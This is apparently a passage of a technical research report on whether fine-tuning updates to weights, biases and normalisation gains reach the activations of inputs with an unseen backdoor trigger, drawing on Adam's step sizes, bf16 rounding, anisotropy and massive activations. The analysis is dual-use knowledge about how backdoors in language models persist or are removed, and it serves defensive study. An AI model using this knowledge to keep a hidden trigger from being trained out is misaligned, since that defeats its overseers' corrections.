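The gradient of a normalisation bias β is the back-propagated error e, and updating β adds the constant WΔβ to the linear layer's output on every input. RMSNorm usually has no such bias, but *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, includes one in its general form. If the toy layer had this bias, a single step would change it by (−0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0) and lower the output by 0.6 on x, t and any other activation.

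That is six times the effect of the layer's ordinary bias, because the weights multiply the error going back and then the shift going forward, which gives the sum of their squares, 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. When one LayerNorm feeds several matrices, each matrix turns Δβ into a different constant. In an attention layer without rotary position encoding, the constant added to the keys cancels in the softmax, as a key bias does, but the constants added to the queries and values still have an effect.

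### Gains stored as 1 + g

Some models store each gain as its difference from 1 and multiply the normalised activation by 1 + g, with g starting at 0. The gradient is the same as when the gain is stored directly, so a step of plain gradient descent changes the model's output for any input, trained or unseen, by the same amount under either method.

Weight decay affects the two forms of gain differently. *Megalodon* (2024) adopts the 1 + g form because decay pulls ordinary gains towards 0, away from their starting value, but pulls 1 + g towards 1. Suppose a trained gain is 0.7 and decay shrinks every stored number by 0.1%. An ordinary gain falls to 0.6993. In the 1 + g form, g goes from −0.3 to −0.2997, so the gain rises to 0.7003. Decay on ordinary gains therefore weakens everything that passes through the normalisation, on both clean and trigger inputs. In the 1 + g form, decay gradually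 reduces the differences between coordinates that earlier training produced. Many training set-ups exempt gains from weight decay, which makes the choice of form matter much less.

### Gains on queries and keys

Some attention layers normalise each query and key before comparing them, to keep the attention scores from growing out of control in training, and often multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain. Without rotary position encoding, the score between a query and a key is the sum over coordinates of (query gain × key gain × normalised query coordinate × normalised key coordinate), divided by a constant. An update to either gain changes how much each coordinate contributes to the score, which alters which tokens the layer attends to but not their value vectors.

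Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, point out that with QK normalisation, multiplying the whole query matrix by a positive number does not change the output, because the normalisation divides the number out. The gains can still rescale all the attention scores. Larger scores concentrate attention and smaller ones spread it out, by an amount that depends on the input. If a head gives two tokens scores of 1 and 0, cutting the scores by 10% moves the weight on the higher-scoring token from 0.73 to 0.71. At scores of 6 and 0, the same cut moves it from 0.998 to 0.996. The same gain update would therefore barely change a head that already attends almost entirely to a trigger word.

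An update to the query matrix itself still changes another input's query in proportion to the inner product between that input and the training input. Zhang and colleagues examine a gradient term from one token that, on its own, changes only the length of that token's query, which has no effect after normalisation. Because all tokens share the matrix, the term also changes the direction of other tokens' queries, in proportion to the inner product between their inputs and the first token's input.

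A query or key gain generally cannot be folded into the matrix before it, because rescaling individual coordinates there would change the size that the normalisation divides by. *WUSH-KV* (2026) gives the exact condition: a linear transform can pass through such a normalisation only if it preserves lengths and commutes with the gains. If a model uses rotary position encoding, it comes after the gains and rotates pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so each pair's contribution to attention varies differently with distance. Raising the gains of one pair increases its contribution, so an update can also change how attention depends on position.

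### Gains after a sublayer

A model can also normalise what an attention layer or MLP produces before adding it to the running vector:

h ← h + Norm(MLP(Norm(h)))

Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the running vector h, according to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. No matrix directly follows this outer gain, so the gain can't be folded into one. If the normalised output is a, changing the gain by Δg adds Δg ⊙ a to h, and every later layer reads the result. The toy change in gains, (−0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0), adds exactly those amounts to h for a clean token with a = (1, 1, 1, 1), and adds (−0.2, −0.1, +0.1, 0) for a trigger token with a = (1, 1, −1, −1).

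These gains also determine how much a sublayer contributes. Doubling all the weights in its last matrix would have no effect if that matrix has no bias, because the normalisation would halve the result. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters with the outer gains fixed at 1, and these performed only slightly worse than models with learned gains. The learned gains started near 1 and came to differ with depth, which *Peri-LN* interprets as the model adjusting the scale of each sublayer's output. Lowering all the outer gains of one sublayer by 10% would reduce everything it writes by 10%, including anything it writes only when the trigger is present.

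*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) proposes a return to the original transformer's arrangement:

h ← Norm(h + MLP(h))

The gain here multiplies the whole running vector, including what earlier layers added to it. If fine-tuning lowered the gain of one coordinate by 1% at each of 24 successive normalisations, the embedding's contribution to that coordinate would end up about 21% smaller. This estimate ignores what the sublayers add along the way and the small changes in the factors the normalisations divide by.

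## How large are these effects beside those of the weight matrices?

One step on the toy layer lowered the output on the trained activation by 0.4 through the weights and by 0.1 through the bias. The effect through the weights was 4 times larger because the layer has 4 inputs, and a layer in a language model often has a thousand times as many. At that width, a weight update has far more effect than a bias or gain update on almost any activation. The bias update has the larger effect only if the activation is very nearly orthogonal to the training activations, and real activations rarely are. Many share a common direction, so weight updates can shift a layer's output on every input, even in a model without biases.

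### One step of plain gradient descent

Consider a linear layer with d inputs directly behind a normalisation. Assume that the gains are all 1, so every activation has a root mean square of 1 and a length of √d, and that weights, biases and gains share one learning rate η. Training takes one step on a single activation x, and δ is the error signal for one of the layer's outputs. On another activation t, that output changes by

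through the weights: −ηδ(x·t) = −ηδ × d × (cosine of x and t)

through the bias: −ηδ

The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths, so it is 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The two changes are equal when the cosine is 1/d. For d = 4,096, that is a cosine of about 0.00024, or an angle about 0.014 degrees short of a right angle.

The effect of the gains, −ηδ(w₁²x₁t₁ + w₂²x₂t₂ + …), also depends on the weights. Suppose these are independent random numbers of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the output at a size of about 1. Each squared weight then averages 1/d. When t is x itself, the sum has d terms of about 1/d and comes to about 1, so the gains have roughly the same effect as the bias. When t is orthogonal to x, the products xᵢtᵢ add up to zero, so the sum would cancel if the squared weights were all equal. Because they vary,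 the d terms, each of random sign and size about 1/d, typically add up to the order of 1/√d. For normally distributed weights, the typical size of the sum is √(2/d), or 0.022 at this width. This makes the gains' effect about a forty-fifth of the bias's, and it can go in either direction.

The table gives the changes at d = 4,096 as multiples of −ηδ.

| Cosine of t and x | Through the weights | Through the bias | Through the gains |
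|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (t is x itself) | 4,096 | 1 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 2,048 | 1 | about 0.5 |
| 0.016 | 64 | 1 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| 0.00024 | 1 | 1 | 0 ± 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 ± 0.02 |

The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, or 1/√d. So even when two activations are unrelated, the weight update usually has dozens of times the effect of the bias update, though the sign of the weight update's effect is random.

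Over many training tokens, the random signs matter. If the activations of N tokens point in unrelated directions, their weight effects on t partly cancel, and the total grows only as √N. The total bias effect grows as N if the error signals agree. In this idealised case, the bias effect matches the weight effect after about d tokens, here 4,096, and a single training batch can easily contain more. A bias could then matter a good deal for an unseen trigger, but only because the activations share no direction.

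Some linear layers, such as the last one in an MLP, do not directly follow a normalisation, and their inputs can be smaller. If the inputs' root mean square were 0.1 instead of 1, the weight and bias effects would be equal at a cosine of 0.024. All these ratios assume plain gradient descent and would be different under Adam.

### Gains that serve many outputs

A gain usually feeds thousands of outputs, and each output's error signal contributes to the gain's update. If m outputs have error signals of similar size and random sign, each signal shifts any given output by about 1/√d in a random direction on an orthogonal trigger activation, and the m shifts add up to about √(m/d). The total shift is about 1 with 4,096 outputs, the same size as the bias's effect, and about 2 with 16,384 outputs, as in an MLP four times as wide as its input.

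The gain update's larger shift on an orthogonal trigger is no better aimed at lowering the training loss. The error signals define the direction in which the outputs should move to lower that loss, and a bias update moves them exactly that way on every input. The gain update's shift is mostly unrelated to that direction. Its component along the direction is still only about a forty-fifth of the bias update's, and is as likely to point the wrong way as the right one. A gain update therefore changes the outputs considerably on such a trigger but has no tendency to suppress what the trigger sets off. Trained weights are not random, so a real model could do better or worse than this.

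### How close to orthogonal real activations are

Activations are anisotropic if they point in similar directions more often than random vectors would. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) uses this measure, splits it into one contribution per coordinate, and finds that a few "rogue" coordinates account for most of it.

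Published averages vary widely between models, but all are far above 0.00024. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports values above 0.85 at middle depth across five model families, including Qwen3 and BLOOM, although one model, XGLM-4.5B, fell to 0.57 partway through. At 0.85, the weight update in a layer 4,096 wide would have about 3,500 times the effect of the bias update. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) compared activations from 44 short texts and found a common direction throughout GPT-2 models of every size. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models had much lower but nonzero averages. Even at an average of 0.01, the weight update would have about 40 times the effect of the bias update.

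Even vectors that look unrelated are seldom orthogonal enough for the bias update to have a larger effect than the weight update. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compares what one Llama layer adds to the running vector for one token with what the next layer adds for a different token. The cosines average −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the spread of random directions. If they follow a normal distribution, only about 0.6% of pairs fall within 0.00024 of zero. The comparison only illustrates how rare near-perfect orthogonality is, because the vectors are not two inputs to the same layer.

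Most of these measurements are of the running vector h, but a linear layer usually receives a normalised version of it. Dividing by the root mean square doesn't change cosines, but multiplying by the gains can, and so can LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean. If a few large coordinates account for most of the cosine and training has given them small gains, as in the model from *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, the linear layer's inputs are less similar than the figures for h suggest.

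Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, measured the inputs to the MLP directly while looking for the cause of the extreme activation values that make training in 4-bit arithmetic unstable. Late in the training of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, nearly all tokens' activations in the deepest layer had a positive cosine similarity with the average activation, while their cosine similarities with another major direction had mixed signs. The average activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the strongest direction in the activations.

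Activations already share a common direction when fine-tuning starts, although two studies differ on when it develops. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) concludes that it forms mainly early in training and persists through smaller later updates. Cao and colleagues found that the average activation kept growing relative to the rest as training went on, most clearly in the early and middle layers.

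### The shared mean as a built-in bias

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each activation in a layer as a vector μ, shared by all tokens, plus random variation. Under this model, a weight update has a constant effect similar to that of a bias update. If x and t in the toy layer both had a fifth coordinate equal to 2, their inner product, ignoring normalisation, would be 4 instead of 0. One step on x would then lower the output on t by 0.4 through the weights, compared with 0.1 through a bias. In general, a coordinate that equals c on every input gives the weights a constant effect c² times that of a bias.

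For a mean spread over many coordinates, the multiplier is the squared length of μ. After an RMSNorm with gains of 1, all activations have the same length, so the average cosine between them is the squared length of μ divided by the layer's width. An average cosine of 0.5 in a layer 4,096 wide gives a multiplier of 2,048.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found that the average cosine similarity rose and fell with the length of the mean activation vector across the layers of several models. Some speech models, such as HuBERT, did not show this pattern, possibly because the length of the mean also depends on the overall size of the activations, which normalisation removes.

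Cao and colleagues show that the weight gradient splits exactly into two parts. One pairs each activation's deviation from the mean with the deviation of its error signal. The other is the mean activation times the mean error signal, multiplied by the number of tokens. Applied to a new activation t, the second part of the update gives

(μ·t) × Δb

where Δb is the update that a bias would have received, whether or not the layer has one. If t contains the mean in full and otherwise varies independently of it, μ·t is close to the squared length of μ. A layer without a bias then shifts its output in the same direction as a bias update would, but 2,048 times as far when the average cosine is 0.5. Adding a real bias to that layer would increase the shift by only about 0.05%.

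Like a bias update, this shift disappears when the error signals cancel. Cao and colleagues report that error signals have a weaker common component than activations do, so the shift will often be much smaller than it would be if the error signals were identical.

The shift also moves the layer's outputs on clean and trigger inputs together. Suppose a backdoor works through the part of t that differs from the mean, and this part is orthogonal to everything in training. Both outputs then change by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same, so the update reaches the trigger input without weakening the layer's response to the trigger itself. The effect on the model's final behaviour depends on the later layers, which are not linear.

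Weights can also act like a bias inside an MLP, because a ReLU's outputs are never negative and so have a positive mean. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trained small networks from scratch and found that the weights applied to the outputs of such functions drifted downwards in the first steps. This also pushed down the inputs to the next nonlinear function, and in most of their networks 60 to 80% of these inputs ended up negative. The same drift occurred when the team trained on random numbers. The first layer's weights, whose inputs had not passed through a ReLU, did not drift, as one would expect if the positive mean causes the drift. However, the experiments cover early training and not fine-tuning. Many current models also multiply the output of their nonlinear function by the output of another linear layer, which can be positive or negative, and this may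 remove much of the positive mean.

### Massive activations

In some models, a few tokens have coordinates so large that they determine almost the whole activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined LLaMA2-7B, which has no bias vectors. Across 100 texts, its two largest coordinates averaged 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical coordinate had a magnitude of about 0.2. These large values always occurred in the same two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

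The team changed the massive activations partway through the model and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. When the team fixed the massive activations at their average values, accuracy was 68.94%. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being present but hardly on how they vary from text to text, so they act like a bias.

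Massive activations affect other tokens through attention. In the layers after they appear, most attention goes to the tokens that hold them. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Their value vectors add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position, and Sun and colleagues found that this vector was very similar across different prompts. They also trained three small GPT-2 models. One had an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which could supply this constant vector directly. All three models performed equally well, but the one with the extra keys and values did not develop massive activations.

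These sinks let weight updates reach trigger prompts. After RMSNorm, and before the gains, the first token's activation in LLaMA2-7B is roughly 55 in one coordinate, −32 in another and close to zero everywhere else. The first-token activations of a clean prompt and a trigger prompt therefore have a cosine very near 1. They are identical if every prompt opens with the same start marker, because a token in these models attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Error signals from later tokens flow back through attention to the first token's value vector and update the value matrix. This update changes the first token's value vector by the same amount in a trigger prompt. Since most tokens attend to the first token, the change spreads through the prompt much as a value-bias update would. A trigger later in the prompt cannot change the first token's value vector, though it may change how strongly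 other tokens attend to it.

A gain update, by contrast, can affect the first token only through that token's two large coordinates, since the rest are nearly zero. The gains on those coordinates can matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which setting unusually large gains to zero ruined a model's performance. In LLaMA2-13B, the coordinate involved was one that holds massive activations.

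Massive activations can make anisotropy look more general than it is. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) measures anisotropy as the share of the activations' total squared size along the strongest direction. It proves that one sufficiently large token raises this share even if the other tokens are orthogonal to it. Normalisation gives every token the same size before a linear layer, so a high share in the running vector does not by itself mean that weight updates affect ordinary tokens strongly. The average cosine between random tokens is a better guide to the effect on ordinary tokens.

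### The shift that narrow fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text

If weight updates can act like biases, fine-tuning on one subject should shift a model's activations even on text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such a shift and could identify the training subject from it. They studied 33 models fine-tuned from seven original models of 1 to 32 billion parameters in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Twenty had learnt false facts from synthetic documents, and six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six gave hints about a secret word in a game. The last had been trained on lists of numbers, from which it acquired a preference for cats.

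Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. It then averages the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across samples, at each of the first five token positions. The team interpreted these averages mainly by inserting a scaled average into a simple prompt and recording which tokens the model then predicted, and by adding a scaled average to every token's activation while the fine-tuned model answered everyday requests.

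At the most informative position, 20 to 80% of the top 20 predicted tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the relevant tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When the team added the average difference while this model was writing a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

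To test how much information the shift carries, the team gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models when it could also ask the original and fine-tuned models five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. An agent that could only question the models, with up to 50 questions, did so for 39%. Language models graded the answers, but alternative graders led to the same conclusion.

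The shift also affected the models' predictions. In some of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues set each activation's component along the average difference to the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse, while predictions on ordinary text improved slightly in the Qwen3 and Llama models. In the Gemma model, the result on ordinary text was no clearer than for randomly chosen differences. They interpret the shift as overfitting. Every fine-tuning document involves the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Error signals also agree when the documents share a subject, and a bias-like update then grows large.

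Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the shift. This may be because the added text produces error signals that point in other directions, although the study does not establish the mechanism. With one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the readable traces shrank substantially, and with equal amounts the agent no longer identified the subject reliably. In one Llama model, mixing also meant that the model learnt the false facts less well.

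Bias parameters cannot be the main cause of the shift. Most of the 33 models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the existing parameters and trains small matrices added to the weight matrices. The Llama and Gemma models also have no biases in their linear layers. When the team retrained three small models with all parameters trainable, the shift was only slightly stronger. Weight updates alone can therefore shift a bias-free model's activations on text unrelated to its training, and they probably cause a similar shift on a prompt with an unseen trigger.

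It is less clear that ordinary safety fine-tuning does the same. Minder and colleagues compared original models with their chat versions, which were trained on a broad range of conversations, and found little or no readable trace. Safety training on varied prompts may be more like this chat training than like training on 40,000 documents about one false fact. The shift from narrow training also carried less information at later token positions, so unlike a bias update, it is not the same vector throughout a text. The experiments show that narrow training affects unrelated inputs, but none of them tested a backdoor, so they don't show that the resulting shift would remove a behaviour that a trigger sets off.

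## How far do biases and gains move in actual fine-tuning?

Under plain gradient descent, the size of a parameter's step depends on the size of its gradient. Developers of language models usually train with Adam or its close relative AdamW, whose step sizes hardly depend on the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which is common in fine-tuning, a thousand steps move a bias or gain by about 0.01 at most, which is 1% of a gain near 1. Many models also store their parameters in bf16, which is too coarse to record a single step of 0.00001 on a gain near 1, so some updates to gains never affect any input.

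### Adam's step size

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the parameter by

−η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constant β₁ is usually 0.9, and β₂ is usually 0.95 or 0.999. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is the same at every step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so the parameter moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss. Multiplying every gradient by a thousand also multiplies m̂ and √v̂ by a thousand, which leaves the step unchanged.

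A thousand such steps add up to 0.01, but this isn't a strict limit. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that one step can't exceed 1.41η when β₂ is 0.95, or 10η when it is 0.999. They also give tighter limits of about 1.16η and 7.27η. To get near the 7.27η limit, they had to give Adam 100,000 gradients close to zero and then a series of large equal ones, which produced a peak of 6.57η. A neuron that stays silent for much of training and then starts to fire would have a milder version of this pattern. After 1,000 silent steps, Adam's update formula gives a peak of about 5η for its bias.

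Most parameters move less than 0.01, because their gradients vary from batch to batch. If a gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ, m̂ settles near μ and √v̂ near √(μ² + σ²). A bias whose gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 therefore moves about 0.32η per step on average, or 0.003 in a thousand steps. If the mean is zero, the steps mostly cancel, and the bias typically ends up about 0.0003 from its starting point. Many runs reduce the learning rate to zero by the end, which roughly halves these distances. Under Adam, the distance a bias moves therefore depends on how well the error signals agree, but not on their size.

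The same change is much larger relative to a typical weight than to a typical gain. Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight magnitudes between 0.0098 and 0.0177 in five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A shift of 0.01 could double or cancel a typical weight, but would only move a gain from 1 to 0.99.

### Weight updates outside the activation span

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by that weight's own √v̂. The rows of the gradient matrix lie in the activation span, but dividing their entries by different numbers usually moves them out of it.

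Suppose a layer without normalisation has weights (2, 1, 1, 0) and trains on x = (3, 1, 1, 1), with an error signal of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The trigger activation t = (1, −1, −1, −1) is orthogonal to x. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which lowers the output on x by 1.2 and leaves the output on t at 0. Adam's first step changes every weight by −0.1, which lowers the output on x by 0.6 but moves the output on t in the wrong direction, up to 0.2. A bias update would have lowered the output on t by 0.1 under either method.

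We can estimate the typical size of this effect in a layer with d = 4,096 inputs. Let the coordinates of x be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Draw t in the same way and subtract its component along x, so that the two are orthogonal. Adam's first step changes the weights of one output by η times the signs of x's coordinates (up to an overall sign), so the output on t changes by η times

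sign(x₁)t₁ + sign(x₂)t₂ + …

The vector of signs has squared length d. The coordinates of x have an average magnitude of √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a share 2/π of this squared length lies along x, where it has no effect on t. The component orthogonal to x accounts for the other 36%, and its inner product with t is random, with a typical size of √((1 − 2/π)d) ≈ 39. A bias step changes the same output by η, so the weight step has about 39 times the effect.

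The table compares one step of each method on this orthogonal trigger activation, with the bias step set to 1. For the gains, the calculation assumes a single output and normally distributed weights of typical size 1/√d.

| Parameters | Plain gradient descent | Adam, first step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 | ±39 |
| Bias | 1 | 1 |
| Gains | ±0.02 | ±0.8 |

The weights have by far the largest effect under Adam, but only the bias reliably moves the output in the direction that training favours.

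The estimate covers one step on one activation, with the same learning rate for weights and biases. It also applies to a longer run if every weight's gradient stays about the same throughout. With noisy gradients, √v̂ settles near each weight's typical gradient size. If that size is similar across the weights of one output, Adam divides their gradients by about the same number, and the update stays close to the activation span. The typical sizes differ because real activations have a few coordinates far larger than the rest, but 39 is probably still too high for the average step of a long run.

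### Weight decay, LoRA and Muon

Fine-tuning code often treats biases and gains differently from weight matrices. For example, the default trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library does not apply weight decay to biases or normalisation parameters. PyTorch's AdamW applies it to every parameter it receives, unless the user puts some of them in a separate group with weight decay set to zero.

The exemption makes little difference in a short run, since a thousand steps of decay at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a strength of 0.01 would only take a gain from 1 to 0.9999. Decay may do nothing to parameters kept only in bf16. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, points out that in two widely used robotics codebases the decay at each step is so small that rounding removes it.

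LoRA trains only the small matrices it adds, so it normally leaves biases and gains unchanged. In Hugging Face's PEFT library, the most common implementation, bias training is off by default, and gains stay frozen unless the user lists them. Fine-tuning with these defaults therefore produces no bias or gain updates that could reach a trigger input.

LoRA's weight updates, however, can leave the activation span even under plain gradient descent. LoRA writes the change to a matrix as ΔW = BA, where A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is small. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. The first step changes only B, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor, and the layer's response to another activation t becomes

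ΔW·t = −ηδ (Ax · At)

The inner product on the right is between Ax and At, two lists of r numbers. The random matrix A mixes the input directions, so two activations that are orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions are rarely orthogonal in 16. When x and t are orthogonal and of equal length, Ax and At are unrelated random lists, and their inner product is typically 1/√r times the inner product of Ax with itself. At r = 16, the trigger activation gets about a quarter of the effect, again in a random direction.

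Muon, a newer optimiser, takes the running average of a weight matrix's gradients and replaces it with a matrix whose singular values, the strengths of its separate directions, are all about equal. This operation makes sense only for matrices, and Keller Jordan's original code and most later recipes use AdamW for biases and gains. Each row of Muon's update is still a weighted sum of the rows of the running average, so, apart from weight decay, Muon's updates satisfy the span rule, unlike Adam's. If a trigger direction is exactly absent from the training activations, only the biases and gains in such a set-up can change a layer's response to it. If the direction is faintly present, equalising the singular values can make its update as large as any other direction's.

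### Rounding in bf16

A bf16 number keeps eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 1 and 2, the gap is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078. If training adds each update directly to a bf16 parameter, the result is rounded to the nearest bf16 number, so an update smaller than half the gap leaves the parameter unchanged. According to Singh, an update smaller than 1/512 of a parameter's magnitude is always lost, and one of up to 1/256 is lost for some values.

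Many training set-ups avoid this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of every parameter. The small steps add up in the master copy, and the model computes with a version rounded to bf16. The rounded version changes only once the total has crossed half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values. The table shows how long that takes for parameters that start on a bf16 value and move 0.00001 in the same direction at every step.

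| Parameter | Gap between bf16 neighbours | Steps until the rounded value changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 1 |
| Weight of 0.01 | 0.000061 | 4 |
| Bias of 0.3 | 0.0020 | 98 |
| Gain of 1.2 | 0.0078 | 391 |
| Bias of 10 | 0.0625 | about 3,125 |

Without a master copy, only the weight of 0.001 would ever change. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) notes that rounding tends to freeze the largest parameters, with exceptions at powers of two. A gain of exactly 1 is one exception, because the next representable number below it is half as far away as the next one above. If the master copy of this gain falls by 0.00001 per step, the rounded gain stays at 1 for 195 steps and then drops to 0.9961. After a thousand steps, the master copy is 0.99 and the model computes with 0.9883.

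When a model computes with bf16 copies of all its parameters, a gain update too small to change the rounded value has no effect on clean or trigger inputs. Some training code keeps the normalisation layers in 32 bits, so these small updates do affect the model during training, but they can vanish when developers save or run the finished model in bf16.

Singh read the fine-tuning code of 12 open projects for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe stored at least some trainable parameters in bf16 with no 32-bit master copy. Four of the nine trained full weight matrices this way. The other five trained LoRA matrices, whose learning rates are high enough that rounding to bf16 does not erase the steps.

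Singh then fine-tuned two of the models and counted the erased updates. In SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, direct bf16 training at a learning rate of 0.0001 erased 79 to 99% of them, although the minimum estimated from the weights alone was only 12%. The actual share was higher because most of Adam's steps are well below the learning rate. With a master copy, at most 0.2% of the parameters stayed the same in any step.

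The lost updates hurt task performance. On a simulated test of moving objects, the larger model, π₀.₅, succeeded 89.0% of the time when most of its parameters had no master copy and 97.7% when all of them did. At a tenth of the default learning rate, the success rates were 5.1% and 80.9%, though even the better model was undertrained. The training loss kept falling in the runs that failed, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. Singh's counts pool all the parameters stored in bf16, but by the 1/512 rule, a gain near 1 stored that way would need a single step of about 0.002 to change, which is 20 times SmolVLA's default learning rate.

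Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, found a related effect in language models. They trained every parameter in the chosen blocks, including the normalisation parameters. Their analysis predicts that with direct bf16 updates, halving the learning rate reduces the first-order improvement in the loss per step to about a quarter of its previous value, because only half as many parameter updates survive rounding and each is half as large.

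They also tested stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. If each update should raise a gain just above 1 by 0.00001, the gain has about a 1 in 780 chance of jumping by 0.0078 at each step. Over a thousand steps it would make 1.3 jumps on average, for the intended total increase of 0.01.

### Gains after reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of how parameters change in fine-tuning, in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, counting two bf16 values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5 and 96.0% of the parameters were unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

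The paper breaks the figures down by layer for DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and PRIME, which rewards individual steps of reasoning. Attention and MLP matrices all changed to a similar extent, but the normalisation parameters were "almost never updated".

This is weak evidence that gains play almost no part in reinforcement learning, because the comparison could miss small changes. Neighbouring bf16 values are at least 0.0039 apart for any gain above 0.5, and a change would only show up after a gain had moved by at least half the gap. Miahi and Belilovsky give about 0.000001 as the standard learning rate in reinforcement learning. At that rate, a gain between 0.5 and 1 would need nearly 2,000 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed, and a gain between 1 and 2 would need about 3,900. We should therefore expect a gain to appear unchanged in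 most runs, even if every step pushed it the same way.

Mukherjee and colleagues mainly attribute the unchanged parameters to training on text close to what the model already writes, which requires little change. Later studies attribute more of the effect to rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models and found that, at every step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero but about 99% of the parameters kept the same bf16 value. So nearly all the parameters received a training signal, but most of the resulting changes were too small to appear in the rounded copy. Their runs lasted 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. A gain that moved by that amount in the same direction at every step would have changed by 0.0012, less than the 0.002 needed to change a stored gain of 1.

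Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison on a newer set of models with a test suited to bf16. Under a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, a small weight such as 0.001 can move to the next bf16 value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a parameter as unchanged only if its values before and after training differed by less than 0.1% of its size, which in bf16 means that they must be identical. By this test, 36 to 92% of the parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 19% after supervised fine-tuning.

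When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged did change, as expected if rounding had been hiding small updates. But they don't think rounding explains everything, because five separately trained versions of one model tended to change the same weights. In the query matrix of one block, the overlap was about 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. They conclude that reinforcement learning updates some weights more strongly than others, and that bf16 rounding then hides the smaller updates.

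These percentages mainly describe weight matrices and are almost no help in judging whether gains change. LLaMA2-7B, for instance, has about 266,000 gains, or 0.004% of its parameters, so all of them could change or stay fixed without noticeably affecting the totals. Rounding is enough to explain the result for gains, but that is an inference from their magnitude. Comparing gains saved in 32 bits before and after training would show whether they change slightly or stay fixed.

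Weight updates that are lost in rounding can still matter when there are many of them. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) compared the 32-bit master copy of a model with the bf16 copy that generates answers during reinforcement learning. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 0.4 to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step. Over time, the probabilities that the two copies gave to the same token came to differ by a typical factor of 1.1 to 1.6. With the Muon optimizer at the same learning rate of 0.000001, almost none of the rounded weights changed in a step.

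In reinforcement learning at these learning rates, then, gains near 1 and large biases probably contribute nothing to how a bf16 model responds to a trigger. They are more likely to contribute in supervised fine-tuning. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a gain whose gradient keeps its sign changes its stored value after a few hundred steps, provided a master copy accumulates the updates.

### When only LayerNorm is trained

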